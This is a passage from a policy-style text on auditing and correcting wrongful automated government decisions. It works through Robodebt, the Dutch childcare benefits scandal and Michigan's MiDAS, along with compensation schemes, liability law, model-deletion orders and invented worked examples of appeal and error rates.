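The audit can also miss discrimination that operates through ordinary qualifications. When Barach reversed every flagged decision in the census data, women's acceptance rate rose from about 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Much of the remaining gap came from education and working hours, which he had classified as merit and left unchanged. An applicant may work shorter hours because she cares for children, and the software can't determine whether it is fair to hold that against her.

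The audit also needs sensitive data about each applicant. The employer should store this data separately, so that the scoring software can't use it, and have a person review each flagged case. The audit would not help Joan, because her income would still be £1,600 if the agency changed her sex or age in its data.

### Showing sampled cases to outsiders

Checking decisions against the deployer's own policy can't show that the policy is unacceptable. An auditor who re-examines the carer's case will find that she worked ten hours and that the rule requires sixteen, and will mark the decision as correct, as with every other carer's case in the sample. If she appeals, a reviewer bound by the rule will reject her appeal, so her case won't add to the count of reversals either.

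Auditors can expose a bad rule by checking the decisions made under it against a different standard. Some insurers in the HHS Office of Inspector General's sample had refused treatment under their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Auditors using those criteria would have found the refusals correct. The office instead checked the refusals against Medicare's coverage rules, and its physicians found that the patients needed the treatment. But it also reported that official guidance was too vague to settle whether insurers may add such criteria.

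The agency should therefore send some of its sampled cases to outside judges, such as a public panel for disputes about values and independent specialists for disputes about measurement. Most of these should be cases that the agency's own auditors passed, because auditors will pass a decision that follows a bad rule. The judges should see the facts and the rule but not the auditors' verdict, and record whether they find the outcome acceptable and why.

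Suppose the agency's auditors pass 920 of the 1,000 sampled decisions, and outside judges look at a random 200 of those 920. The judges object to 24, or 12%, which suggests they would object to about 7% to 17% of all the decisions that the auditors passed. If 18 of the 24 objections concern people who had cut their hours to look after a relative, the agency should refer the sixteen-hour rule to the minister, even if no carer has ever appealed.

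## Reopening past decisions and compensating people

Joan's agency used the audit sample to estimate how many wrong decisions it had made, but the sample identified only 80 of the people affected. To find the others, staff have to work out what caused each of the 80 errors and search the records for decisions with the same cause. Suppose 30 of the errors come from the payday bug, which puts some wages in the wrong month. Other claimants whose payday fell on a weekend may have lost money in the same way. They shouldn't have to appeal, because the agency already knows what went wrong.

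Reopening these cases takes six steps (the figures are invented):

1. The agency switches off the faulty rule and suspends every debt, deduction and court claim that may depend on it. It does this before it knows how many are wrong, since it can still collect a genuine debt a few months later.
2. Staff search the decision records for claims in which the program counted two wages in one month and none in the month before or after. They go back to the day the faulty code went live, and include people who have since left the benefit, moved or died.
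3. The agency runs corrected code on the 2,600 claims it finds and pays the 2,300 people who qualified. If it has lost a record, it decides in the claimant's favour.
4. It tells the landlords, debt collectors, credit bureaus and other offices that acted on the wrong decision, and asks them to undo what they did.
5. It compensates people for losses that the missing benefit doesn't cover, such as bank charges, an eviction or illness.
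6. It apologises in a letter that explains the fault, names the office responsible and lists what the person can still claim.

Past decisions affected by Joan's other problems are harder to reopen. A false name match looks like a true one in the records, so staff would have to compare dates of birth or ask employers about every match. If the minister adds an exception for carers to the sixteen-hour rule, past refusals will still have been correct under the old rule. Whoever changes the rule should decide at the same time whether carers get back pay.

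### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people through simple arithmetic. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, describes how the scheme worked between July 2015 and November 2019. The welfare department took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period it covered, a method called income averaging. It compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed and the person couldn't explain why, the department recorded a debt.

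For example, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. In this example, the benefit is an invented A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software therefore calculates that she was entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight, and that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she actually owes nothing.

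Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. People on the main unemployment benefit and on Youth Allowance made up 75% of those affected, and between 20% and 40% of recipients had earnings while on these benefits, according to figures in The Conversation from an expert report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission also reported that the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so the department could demand that people explain wages from jobs they had left years earlier.

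The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In late 2014, government lawyers had warned that the law required officials to use people's actual income for each fortnight. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income wouldn't change.

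When people appealed, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but the department kept using it against everyone else. The royal commission found that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent by early 2017, nearly three years before the scheme ended. A deployer that keeps losing appeals on the same point should suspend every decision that depends on that point.

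The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2021 it settled a class action for about A$112 million. The royal commission's report, quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, later called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The commission also published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two claimants used this new evidence to challenge the 2021 settlement. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the compensation scheme.

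The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the original debts and the two settlements, although the government never collected more than A$1 billion of those debts. The refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion.

Eligible people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those who repaid some of an unlawful debt can get A$1,750 without further proof, unless a lawful recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as they paid. People excluded by that recalculation, and those who never repaid anything, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. People can get more through an individual assessment, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Relatives can also claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt contributed to someone's death. On 21 October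 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said that fixed payments would run from October 2026 to March 2027 and that individual payments would start in mid-2028.

Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive compensation. About 125,000 did, which is at most 29% of the people with unlawful debts. The 2021 settlement had not required registration, and one objector told the court that the poor and marginalised people Robodebt had targeted were unlikely to realise they now had to register. The government already held their records and had sent them notices about the settlement. It also gets back any money left in the compensation fund, so it saves money if fewer people claim. A better scheme would send the fixed payment to everyone whose records show they qualify, and require an application only from people seeking more.

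### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose which parents to investigate for childcare benefit fraud. Johari (2026), in *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems*, reports that the algorithm used dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. Amnesty International described it in 2021 as a self-learning model, one that adjusted its scoring as it processed examples. Officials then stopped parents' benefit and demanded large repayments, sometimes over very small irregularities.

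The consequences included serious debt, divorces and the removal of children from their homes, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government decided in 2020 to pay compensation. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation.

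The government at first expected several thousand victims. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the government's answers to the lower house of parliament. At its largest, the main recovery office had the equivalent of over 2,300 full-time staff.

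Much of the work was undoing knock-on effects. Public bodies cancelled €1.06 billion of debt. The operation also paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, an average of €13,921 each, and refunded 1,352 parents for debts they had already repaid. An emergency procedure to prevent evictions and seizures helped 242 parents.

Compensation can raise people's taxes or reduce their benefits if other offices count it as income or savings. The Dutch tax authority has agreed to exclude it from taxable wealth, but the government can't make the same arrangement for victims who have moved abroad, some of whom could lose benefits there. Australians don't have to report their Robodebt settlement as income, but they do have to report changes in their bank balance, which can affect their benefit.

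Money can't undo some of the harm. Authorities removed more than 2,000 children from affected families, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). The government plans to apologise to them in January 2027 and has agreed to reassess some of their files on request, starting with a limited number. A reassessment may allow a child to go home, but many of the children are now young adults.

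### MiDAS

Michigan introduced its MiDAS software in October 2013 to handle unemployment claims. According to former claimants' lawsuits, the program compared their records with employers' reports and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two differed. If the person didn't answer within ten days, it automatically recorded fraud. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

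About 34,000 of the automatic fraud findings were false. Psyche reports that the agency's revenue jumped from $3 million to $69 million, which should have prompted someone to check whether fraud had increased that much. Involving staff helped, but when they worked with MiDAS on a case, about 44% of the fraud findings were still false.

The automatic findings stopped in 2015. By 2017, Michigan had reviewed past cases and refunded about $21 million. A class action over further harm continued, and the state agreed in 2022 to settle it for $20 million.

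| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Income spread evenly over fortnights | Biased selection for checks, then harsh clawbacks | Fraud findings based on mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires |
| **Type of software** | Simple rule | Learned risk model, with officials deciding | Mainly fixed rules, as the lawsuits describe it |
| **Affected** | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025 | About 34,000 false automatic findings |
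| **Warnings** | Legal advice from 2014, then tribunal rulings | Internal legal memo in 2017 | Sudden rise in fraud findings and penalty income |
| **Time to reversal** | Over four years until the scheme stopped | Three years from the memo to the decision to compensate | About two years until automatic findings stopped |
| **Sums paid** | About A$751 million in refunds, with settlements of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million | About €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including support and running costs | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |
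| **Status in late 2026** | Fixed payments under way, individual ones due from mid-2028 | Claims for additional losses continue, with a target of late 2027 | Settled |

Only the Dutch scandal involved a learned model, and even there officials decided how severely to treat the parents it selected. Robodebt harmed far more people with a calculation that a lawyer could have checked before launch. Deployers should therefore also scrutinize systems that don't use machine learning.

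### Flat payments or individual assessment

The Dutch state has tried both flat and individual compensation on the same group of people. A recognised parent receives at least €30,000. Staff also calculate an individual award, which includes 25% of the amount the parent lost and €500 for every half-year the problem lasted. In an invented case where a family lost €8,000 of benefit and the problem lasted ten years, the damages would be €2,000 + €10,000 = €12,000. Adding the lost €8,000 brings the total to €20,000, so the minimum raises it to €30,000. About 60% of recognised parents received exactly the minimum, and the average was about €40,400.

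Parents with larger losses can claim more. Until recently, a committee assessed the actual loss in each case. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from Palmen to parliament, estimates that finishing the cases this way would have taken at least another ten to twenty years.

The government now steers parents towards two quicker routes that pay fixed amounts for particular kinds of harm. Parents can enter their losses on the MijnHerstel website, or tell their story to a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), which works out the amount. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), parents can get an offer through the website in a month, while the foundation takes about three times as long. Four out of five parents still choose the foundation. They may want somebody to listen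 to them, or may not trust a government website after what happened.

| | €30,000 minimum | Fixed amounts for each kind of harm | Individual calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Fastest, after a short first check | One to three months for an offer, plus any queue | At least ten to twenty more years under the old committee |
| **Accuracy** | Overpays people with small losses and underpays those with large ones | Closer to the loss, but can't cover unusually large ones | Closest, if the parent can still prove the loss |
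| **Cost** | High payments, little administration | Moderate administration, more if staff demand proof | High administration for every case |

The quick first check failed to recognise about 14,740 parents whom the fuller assessment later accepted, a third of all recognised victims. A deployer can use a quick check to pay people early, but shouldn't reject anyone on that basis alone.

The flat payment may also have gone to many people who weren't victims. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents didn't qualify. The state had accepted them because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first writing to them. But the authority had a record of letters sent, and government auditors later concluded that this record was accurate. NRC's sources said politicians and senior officials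 had blocked the use of the record because they feared accusations of treating parents unfairly again.

In her letter, Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. The record shows that a standard letter went out, but not how the parent responded, and officials may have wronged the parent in other ways. She refuses to reassess everyone because it would cause distress and delay, and the state has promised that parents won't have to pay compensation back. The record can't prove that 20,000 parents didn't qualify, but it was relevant evidence that staff should have weighed alongside each parent's account from the start. The state now uses the record in objections and court cases.

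A simple comparison helps to decide when a flat payment makes sense. Let $F$ be the payment, $w$ the share of recipients who don't qualify, and $c$ the cost per recipient of checking each case, including the harm from delay and from wrongly rejecting victims. The flat payment is the better choice when

$$wF < c$$

If NRC's figure is right, $w$ is about 46%, and the state wrongly paid an average of about €13,700 per recipient. A reliable check would have been worthwhile if it cost less than that per recipient. With Robodebt's A$1,750 payment, the same error rate would waste only about A$800 per recipient, and investigating someone's lost job or illness could easily cost more. Flat payments therefore work best when they are small.

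Individual assessment costs more when officials demand extensive proof. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel says its method has cost more than planned, partly because the ministry wants to see so many documents. The average additional payment through the foundation has been about €76,000, so some checking is reasonable, but people in severe debt may not have kept receipts from ten years ago. One compromise is to presume that the scandal caused certain losses. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government said it would make that presumption for parents who had repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years only if they gave further support for their claim. In the new individual calculation that opened in 2026, parents have to show that the scandal probably caused each loss.

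Parents who object to a decision often wait too long for a ruling. By the end of 2025, courts had set the recovery office 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The Netherlands' highest administrative court concluded in June 2026 that penalty payments no longer worked as an incentive. The foundation is completing about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the target of late 2027. A bill sent to parliament in October would clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

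A deployer can avoid some of this by paying a modest flat sum at once to everyone the records identify, and letting people claim more afterwards. Robodebt claimants have to choose between the fixed payment and an assessment, so someone who urgently needs A$1,750 may give up a larger claim. The Dutch scheme lets parents claim additional losses on top of the basic award, which is fairer to people who need money quickly.

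### Who pays

A deployer that follows the six steps pays compensation from its own budget. If it refuses, people have to find a legal claim that covers their loss, and each kind of claim covers different harms.

The simplest claim against a public body is for the return of money it took unlawfully. The Robodebt class action began with this claim and another for negligence, which means carelessly causing harm. Neither required proof that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The claimants later added misfeasance in public office, for which they would have had to show that officials acted beyond their powers and that they knew of, or recklessly ignored, both this and the likely harm. Beach thought misfeasance was generally hard to prove, but that the case had become stronger by 2017. He had little doubt that the government would have been liable for its officials' acts.

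Some legal systems also restrict claims for money against the state. The MiDAS claimants had to take their case to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages for a breach of their rights under the state's constitution.

A class action makes small losses worth pursuing, but some of the compensation goes to people other than the claimants. In the Robodebt case, a litigation funder, which finances lawsuits in return for part of the proceeds, will receive A$35 million from the compensation fund. Settling before the facts are known is also risky. The Robodebt claimants accepted A$112 million in 2021 without documents that later helped them obtain another A$475 million. A deployer should publish what it knew before it asks anyone to give up further claims.

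Discrimination law can help people whom a system selected because of their origin, as happened in the Netherlands. In employment cases, a worker who presents enough evidence of unequal treatment can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Johari proposes a similar rule for algorithmic decisions in general. Under such a rule, a deployer could have to show that its system didn't discriminate if an audit sample contained a large unexplained gap between groups. This would suit cases where the deployer holds nearly all the evidence. It wouldn't have helped most Robodebt victims, because irregular work isn't a protected trait.

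The maker of the software may also be liable. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when this is likely but too difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

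The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If Joan lived in the EU, she couldn't use it to recover her £500 or her bank charges, though a person who developed clinical depression after a false fraud finding might have a claim. The directive may not apply if an agency wrote the program for its own use, since it concerns products that businesses supply.

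The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people bringing claims under national law, which in some countries cover financial loss, to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that someone's fault had led to a harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. People in the EU who lose money through a faulty automated decision therefore still depend mainly on national law and, if the deployer has breached the GDPR, on their right to compensation under it.

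### Algorithmic reparation

All these claims require tracing a wrong to a particular deployer. *Algorithmic Reparation* argues that this requirement misses much of the harm, because discrimination builds up across schools, employers, police forces and banks, and software that learns from their records repeats it without any single wrongdoer. The paper criticises the usual technical remedies for assuming that society is otherwise fair and that removing bias from the software will therefore be enough.

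Its example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon removed applicants' sex from the data, but the tool had learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked women down for things like attending a women's college. The company tried to fix the tool and eventually abandoned it. Under a reparative approach, designers would use software to direct jobs, loans or other resources towards people whom institutions have shut out, and would not build some systems.

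One objection is that reparation normally requires an identifiable wrong and wrongdoer. The paper acknowledges this but argues that a remedy limited to such cases will never reach harm spread across many institutions. This is a convincing reason to change policy, but it doesn't establish how much a particular bank should pay, or to whom.

A system that favours a group will also help some members who suffered little and pass over people outside it who suffered a lot. Those who lose a job or a loan as a result may have done nothing wrong, and in many countries they could bring a discrimination claim. Supporters can reply that existing systems also distribute burdens unfairly, and that leaving them alone favours those who are already ahead. A legislature should settle this dispute, as it should the choice between fairness measures.

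A deployer that knows of a fault in its system should offer individual redress before considering reparation for a whole group. Amazon could in principle have rescored past applicants without the penalty for attending a women's college and offered interviews to those who then passed. The case for group reparation is stronger when the records no longer show who lost out, or when the harm began before the people affected applied.

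## Fixing the system and measuring whether correction works

Joan's agency has paid the 2,300 people who lost money to the payday bug. If nobody repairs the code, the bug will stop more payments on the next Sunday payday, and the agency will have to search its records again. An appeal or audit can lead to five kinds of repair: correcting a data source, moving a threshold, retraining a model, rewriting a rule, or withdrawing the system.

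### How much evidence each repair needs

A single appeal can prove a coding error. If the program put Joan's March wage in the wrong month, it will do the same to everyone whose wages arrive in the same way, so the agency can change the code after one confirmed case. A false name match shows only that the matching can fail, and staff have to check a random set of matches to learn how often it does. One wrong prediction proves very little about a model, because every imperfect model is wrong about some people.

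Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another, so the deployer needs evidence about both. Suppose a bank wants to lower its pass mark from 0.9 to 0.8. It has no repayment records for people it refused, so it could lend to a random 200 applicants who scored between the two marks. If 170 repay (invented figures), the bank knows that in that range it was refusing about 17 good borrowers for every 3 bad ones. Somebody still has to decide whether that is too many good borrowers to refuse. The bank could instead keep the threshold and send staff the cases with the least certain predictions.

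Each repair should come with a stopping rule, a condition set in advance that requires the deployer to pause or stop using the system. The limits in this table are invented.

| Repair | Evidence that justifies it | Who may order it | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the data source | Random checks that find repeated errors from one source | Head of the appeals unit | Stop using the payroll match if more than 10 in a random 1,000 matches are wrong |
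| Move a threshold | An audit of both grants and refusals, with the harm each mistake does | Body with authority over the policy | Restore the old threshold if any group's wrongful refusals rise by a tenth |
| Retrain the model | Errors in a random sample that better training data could prevent | Head of the agency, after an independent test | Return decisions to staff if the new model does worse than the old one on fresh cases |
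| Rewrite the rule | A confirmed coding error, a court ruling, or repeated objections from outside judges | Head of the agency for code, minister or legislature for policy | Suspend refusals under the rule if the policy body misses its deadline to answer |
| Withdraw the system | No lawful basis, a failed repair, or a task the system can't do | Head of the agency, a regulator or a court | End use after two failed audits in a row |

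The appeals unit should also be able to pause any system on its own authority, because the manager who bought the software has a reason to delay pausing it. An independent auditor should have to agree before it is restarted.

Repairing a system can't resolve every objection to it. Pi and colleagues found that people challenge anything from one variable to the way a system frames its problem. For example, critics of a program in Argentina that predicted teenage pregnancy said that it oversimplified a complex social problem, an objection that more training data wouldn't address.

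### Setting the limit before launch

Suppose the agency promises that no more than 5% of its refusals will be wrong, and audits a random 1,000 of them every quarter (invented figures). It could agree to pause the software when the entire 95% confidence interval for the error rate is above 5%, which would require at least 66 errors. If it audited only 100 refusals, the same rule would require at least 12 errors, so the agency could keep using the software with a measured error rate of 11%.

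The organisation being audited usually chooses the sample size, the confidence level and the standard for granting appeals, and a smaller audit is less likely to raise an alarm. Agarwal and colleagues warn about the incentive this creates and want someone outside the organisation to set all three in advance.

For decisions that can take away people's homes or income, the agency should have to prove that the software is good enough. It could keep the software running only if the whole interval lies below 5%, which allows at most 38 errors in a sample of 1,000. A smaller sample would make the test harder to pass. The drawback is that software with a true error rate of 4.5% meets the promise but would fail the test more than four times in five. A larger sample reduces that problem.

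The agency should list its tests in advance too. If it runs independent checks on 20 regions, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39.7%. The agency also has to specify in the rule what happens during a pause. In the case of Joan's benefit, payments would continue while staff take over the decisions.

### Four levels of challenge

People outside the agency need a way to start these repairs. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Montréal, proposes four tiers of challenge for AI that cities use to assess and plan public space, such as software that rates how accessible pavements are. The right-hand column adapts them to Joan's agency.

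| Tier | What people can challenge | What they can obtain | At Joan's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal correction | Inaccurate documents or public information about the system | A correction | The website wrongly says that staff check every match |
| Output contestation | A particular output | Review of the data, documents and interpretation behind it | Joan disputes the £1,600 |
| Use contestation | Use beyond the approved purpose | A request to pause that use during a review | The agency starts using the wage match to pick people for fraud interviews |
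| System-level challenge | Systematic harm | An audit, or a review that can end the system's use | A charity shows that the payday bug has stopped hundreds of payments |

The scheme gives a person like Joan somewhere to raise a problem that affects many others too. A panel of 12 to 18 residents would meet every quarter, read the monitoring reports and review contested questions. A council committee would authorise high-impact systems, and an independent office would hear appeals and could commission audits. Mushkani also wants contracts to state the price of audits and retraining, let the city pause the system or return to an earlier version, and set the conditions for retiring it. Without these terms, the vendor may be able to charge whatever it likes for a repair.

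The residents' panel could block a badly framed project before launch, but once the system is running it could only recommend a pause. A city that adopts the scheme should let the panel order a short pause. The city also has to define "systematic" with a number, or officials can treat every complaint as an isolated case. Residents can rarely prove systematic harm from outside, so an adverse audit result should open the fourth tier automatically.

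Nobody has yet tested the scheme through a full cycle of purchase, complaint, update and retirement. Mushkani acknowledges that procurement law, vendors' intellectual property claims and tight budgets could weaken it, and that a city could complete every document without changing anything.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, determined students' final-year grades with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) recounts that students protested and that critics feared discrimination against poorer students. One of the main criticisms was that students had no process for appealing their grades. Officials scrapped the algorithm's grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

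Individual appeals would have been a poor remedy even if students had been able to make them, because strong students at schools with weak past results all had the same objection to the method. Students also needed their grades quickly to take up university places. Because teachers had already assessed the students, officials could withdraw the algorithm without leaving anyone ungraded.

The case for withdrawing the algorithm was that it could lower a student's grade because of her school's record, which she couldn't change and which wasn't evidence of her own work. The switch to teachers' grades doesn't prove that those grades were more accurate. Teachers knew their students, but some may have been generous or biased, and there were no exam results to check either method against.

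Protest is also an unreliable way to get a faulty system withdrawn. The students received their results at the same time, knew that an algorithm had produced them, and had parents and teachers to support them. People received Robodebt letters individually and at different times, and the scheme ran for more than four years. A rule written before results day could have required the grading algorithm to be withdrawn if tests on earlier years, when students had sat exams, showed large errors for particular kinds of school.

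### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can go further and make a company destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first ordered this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy it accused of deceptively collecting Facebook users' data. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the order covered the data and "any algorithms or equations" that originated from them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains that deleting the data alone may not be enough, because a model can remain in use after its training data are gone.

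South Korea's data protection regulator recently ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely individual customers were to have enough money for their purchases in Apple's App Store (PIPC, 2025). To help build the model, the Korean company Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on all its users three times in 2018, including their balances and recent payments, without their consent. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million).

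Sung (2026) reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay in June 2026. The ruling did not concern the order against Alipay. An industry source in The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* said Kakao Pay was considering an appeal.

In the United States, the facial-recognition company Clarifai said in April 2026 that it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid had supplied the photos in 2014. The deletion followed an FTC settlement with OkCupid that carried no fine, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

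American regulators may order deletion less often in future. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures" and that a remedy has to solve the problem, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained open.

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, is cautious about deletion as a remedy. She counts at least nine FTC settlements after Cambridge Analytica that required it, and separates orders about unlawfully collected data from orders about harmful use. Deletion suits unlawful collection better, since it stops a company from profiting from data it should never have had. Even then, deletion can have little effect on the offender but hurt blameless businesses that built products on the model.

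Deleting models is a less suitable remedy when the harm comes from how a system is used. The FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using a facial-recognition system from an outside supplier. The FTC's order required Rite Aid to delete models derived from the data it had collected or used in connection with the system. Lee points out that these may not include the model that did the harm.

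Deleting a model also does nothing for people who have already received a wrong decision, and it can make their cases harder to reopen because nobody can run their data through the model again. A regulator should make the company list everyone affected and preserve the decision records before the model is deleted. If the law allows it, the regulator could keep a sealed copy of the model for pending claims.

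### Repairs that don't work

A deployer that retrains its model only on appealed cases will learn only from the people who appeal. At the invented agency, 20% of the 500 wrongly refused richer claimants appealed, compared with 5% of the 500 poorer ones, and 80% of the appeals in each group succeeded. Suppose the agency also correctly refused 4,500 people in each group, and 5% of them appealed, all unsuccessfully.

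The agency now has 325 appeals from richer people, of which 80 succeeded, and 250 from poorer people, of which 20 succeeded. In the training data, 25% of the richer group's refusals look wrong, compared with 8% of the poorer group's. The true rate is 10% in both groups. The retrained model may therefore become more generous to the richer group, whose members were already better at getting errors corrected.

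Adding the refusals that nobody appealed doesn't help if the agency labels them all as correct. The apparent error rates would then be 1.6% for the richer group and 0.4% for the poorer group. Both are far too low, and the richer group's rate is still four times as high. The agency should train the model on randomly chosen cases that auditors have re-examined, and use appeals mainly to find out what kinds of error to look for. It then needs a different random sample to test the new model, because a model tuned on one set of audited cases will look better on those cases than it really is.

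Tribunal rulings against Robodebt's income averaging set no precedent, so each one helped only the person who had appealed. To avoid this, reviewers should record why each decision was reversed, so that staff can reopen other cases where the same reason applies. Later reviewers should follow the earlier ruling on the same point or explain in writing why the case differs.

Abiri adds that people should be able to petition for a change to the rules, and that deployers should review recurring issues together and explain publicly how appeals have changed their policies. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms also use patterns in outside rulings to clarify inconsistently applied policies, adjust thresholds and improve moderators' training. Their employers, a dispute settlement body and a company that sells moderation software, would benefit if platforms followed this suggestion. The advice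 is still sound when a ruling includes reasons, but a platform learns nothing from a default decision except that it failed to supply the post.

**A repair can also move the errors to other people.** Suppose the agency fixes the payday bug by assigning any wage that arrives on the first or second of a month to the month before (the dates are invented). This helps monthly workers like Joan, whose wages were due on the last day of the month. But if a weekly worker's wage is due on the first, the new code puts it in the wrong month.

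| How claimants receive their wages | Wrong decisions with the old code | Wrong decisions with the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weekly | 200 | 450 |
| **Total** | **1,200** | **550** |

Total errors fall by more than half, while errors among weekly workers more than double. The agency can catch this before launch by running both versions on the same past claims and counting, for each group, how many decisions change in each direction. The fix here is to use the date each wage was due, as the rule always required.

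### Following 8,000 wrong decisions

Correction works only if people get through several steps, and some drop out at each one. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 8,000 people in a year (all figures here are invented). It notifies 90% of them, 10% of those appeal, 70% of the appeals succeed, and the agency carries out 90% of the successful rulings.

| Step | Share who reach it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
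| Wrong decision | | 8,000 |
| Receives notice | 90% | 7,200 |
| Appeals | 10% | 720 |
| Wins | 70% | 504 |
| Agency carries out the ruling | 90% | about 454 |

In one line, the number put right is

$$8{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 454$$

That is 5.7% of the wrong decisions, although three of the four percentages look respectable. Because the percentages are multiplied together, raising any one of them by a tenth of its current value has the same effect on the total. But the share of people who receive notice can't rise above 100%, while the share who appeal could double several times.

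| Improvement | Decisions put right |
|---|---|
| None | 454 |
| Notify everyone | 504 |
| Carry out every ruling | 504 |
| Grant every appeal from a wrongly refused person | 648 |
| Raise the share who appeal from 10% to 20% | 907 |

The agency should therefore improve take-up first. The gain may be smaller than the table shows, because people who need encouragement to appeal may have less evidence. If the extra 720 people won only half their appeals, the total would be about 778, still more than any other change in the table achieves. The agency should also carry out the 50 or so outstanding rulings at once, since it already knows what it owes and to whom.

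The agency can also correct wrong decisions without waiting for people to appeal. If one coding error caused 3,000 of the 8,000 wrong decisions, and a search of the records finds and corrects 80% of those, the agency corrects 2,400 decisions, more than five times as many as the appeals did.

### Why the overturn rate misleads

The overturn rate also depends on appeals from people the agency refused correctly. Suppose the 8,000 wrong refusals are among 100,000 refusals in total, 1% of the correctly refused people appeal, and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of those appeals. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

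| Situation | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals put right | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34% | 454 | 7,546 |
| 5% of correctly refused people appeal | 14% | 454 | 7,546 |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors | 18% | 227 | 7,773 |
| The agency makes half as many wrong refusals | 23% | 227 | 3,773 |

The rate falls in every row after the first, but only the last row describes a better system. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because it can result from careless first decisions, lenient reviewers or a process that only people with excellent cases use.

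### What to publish

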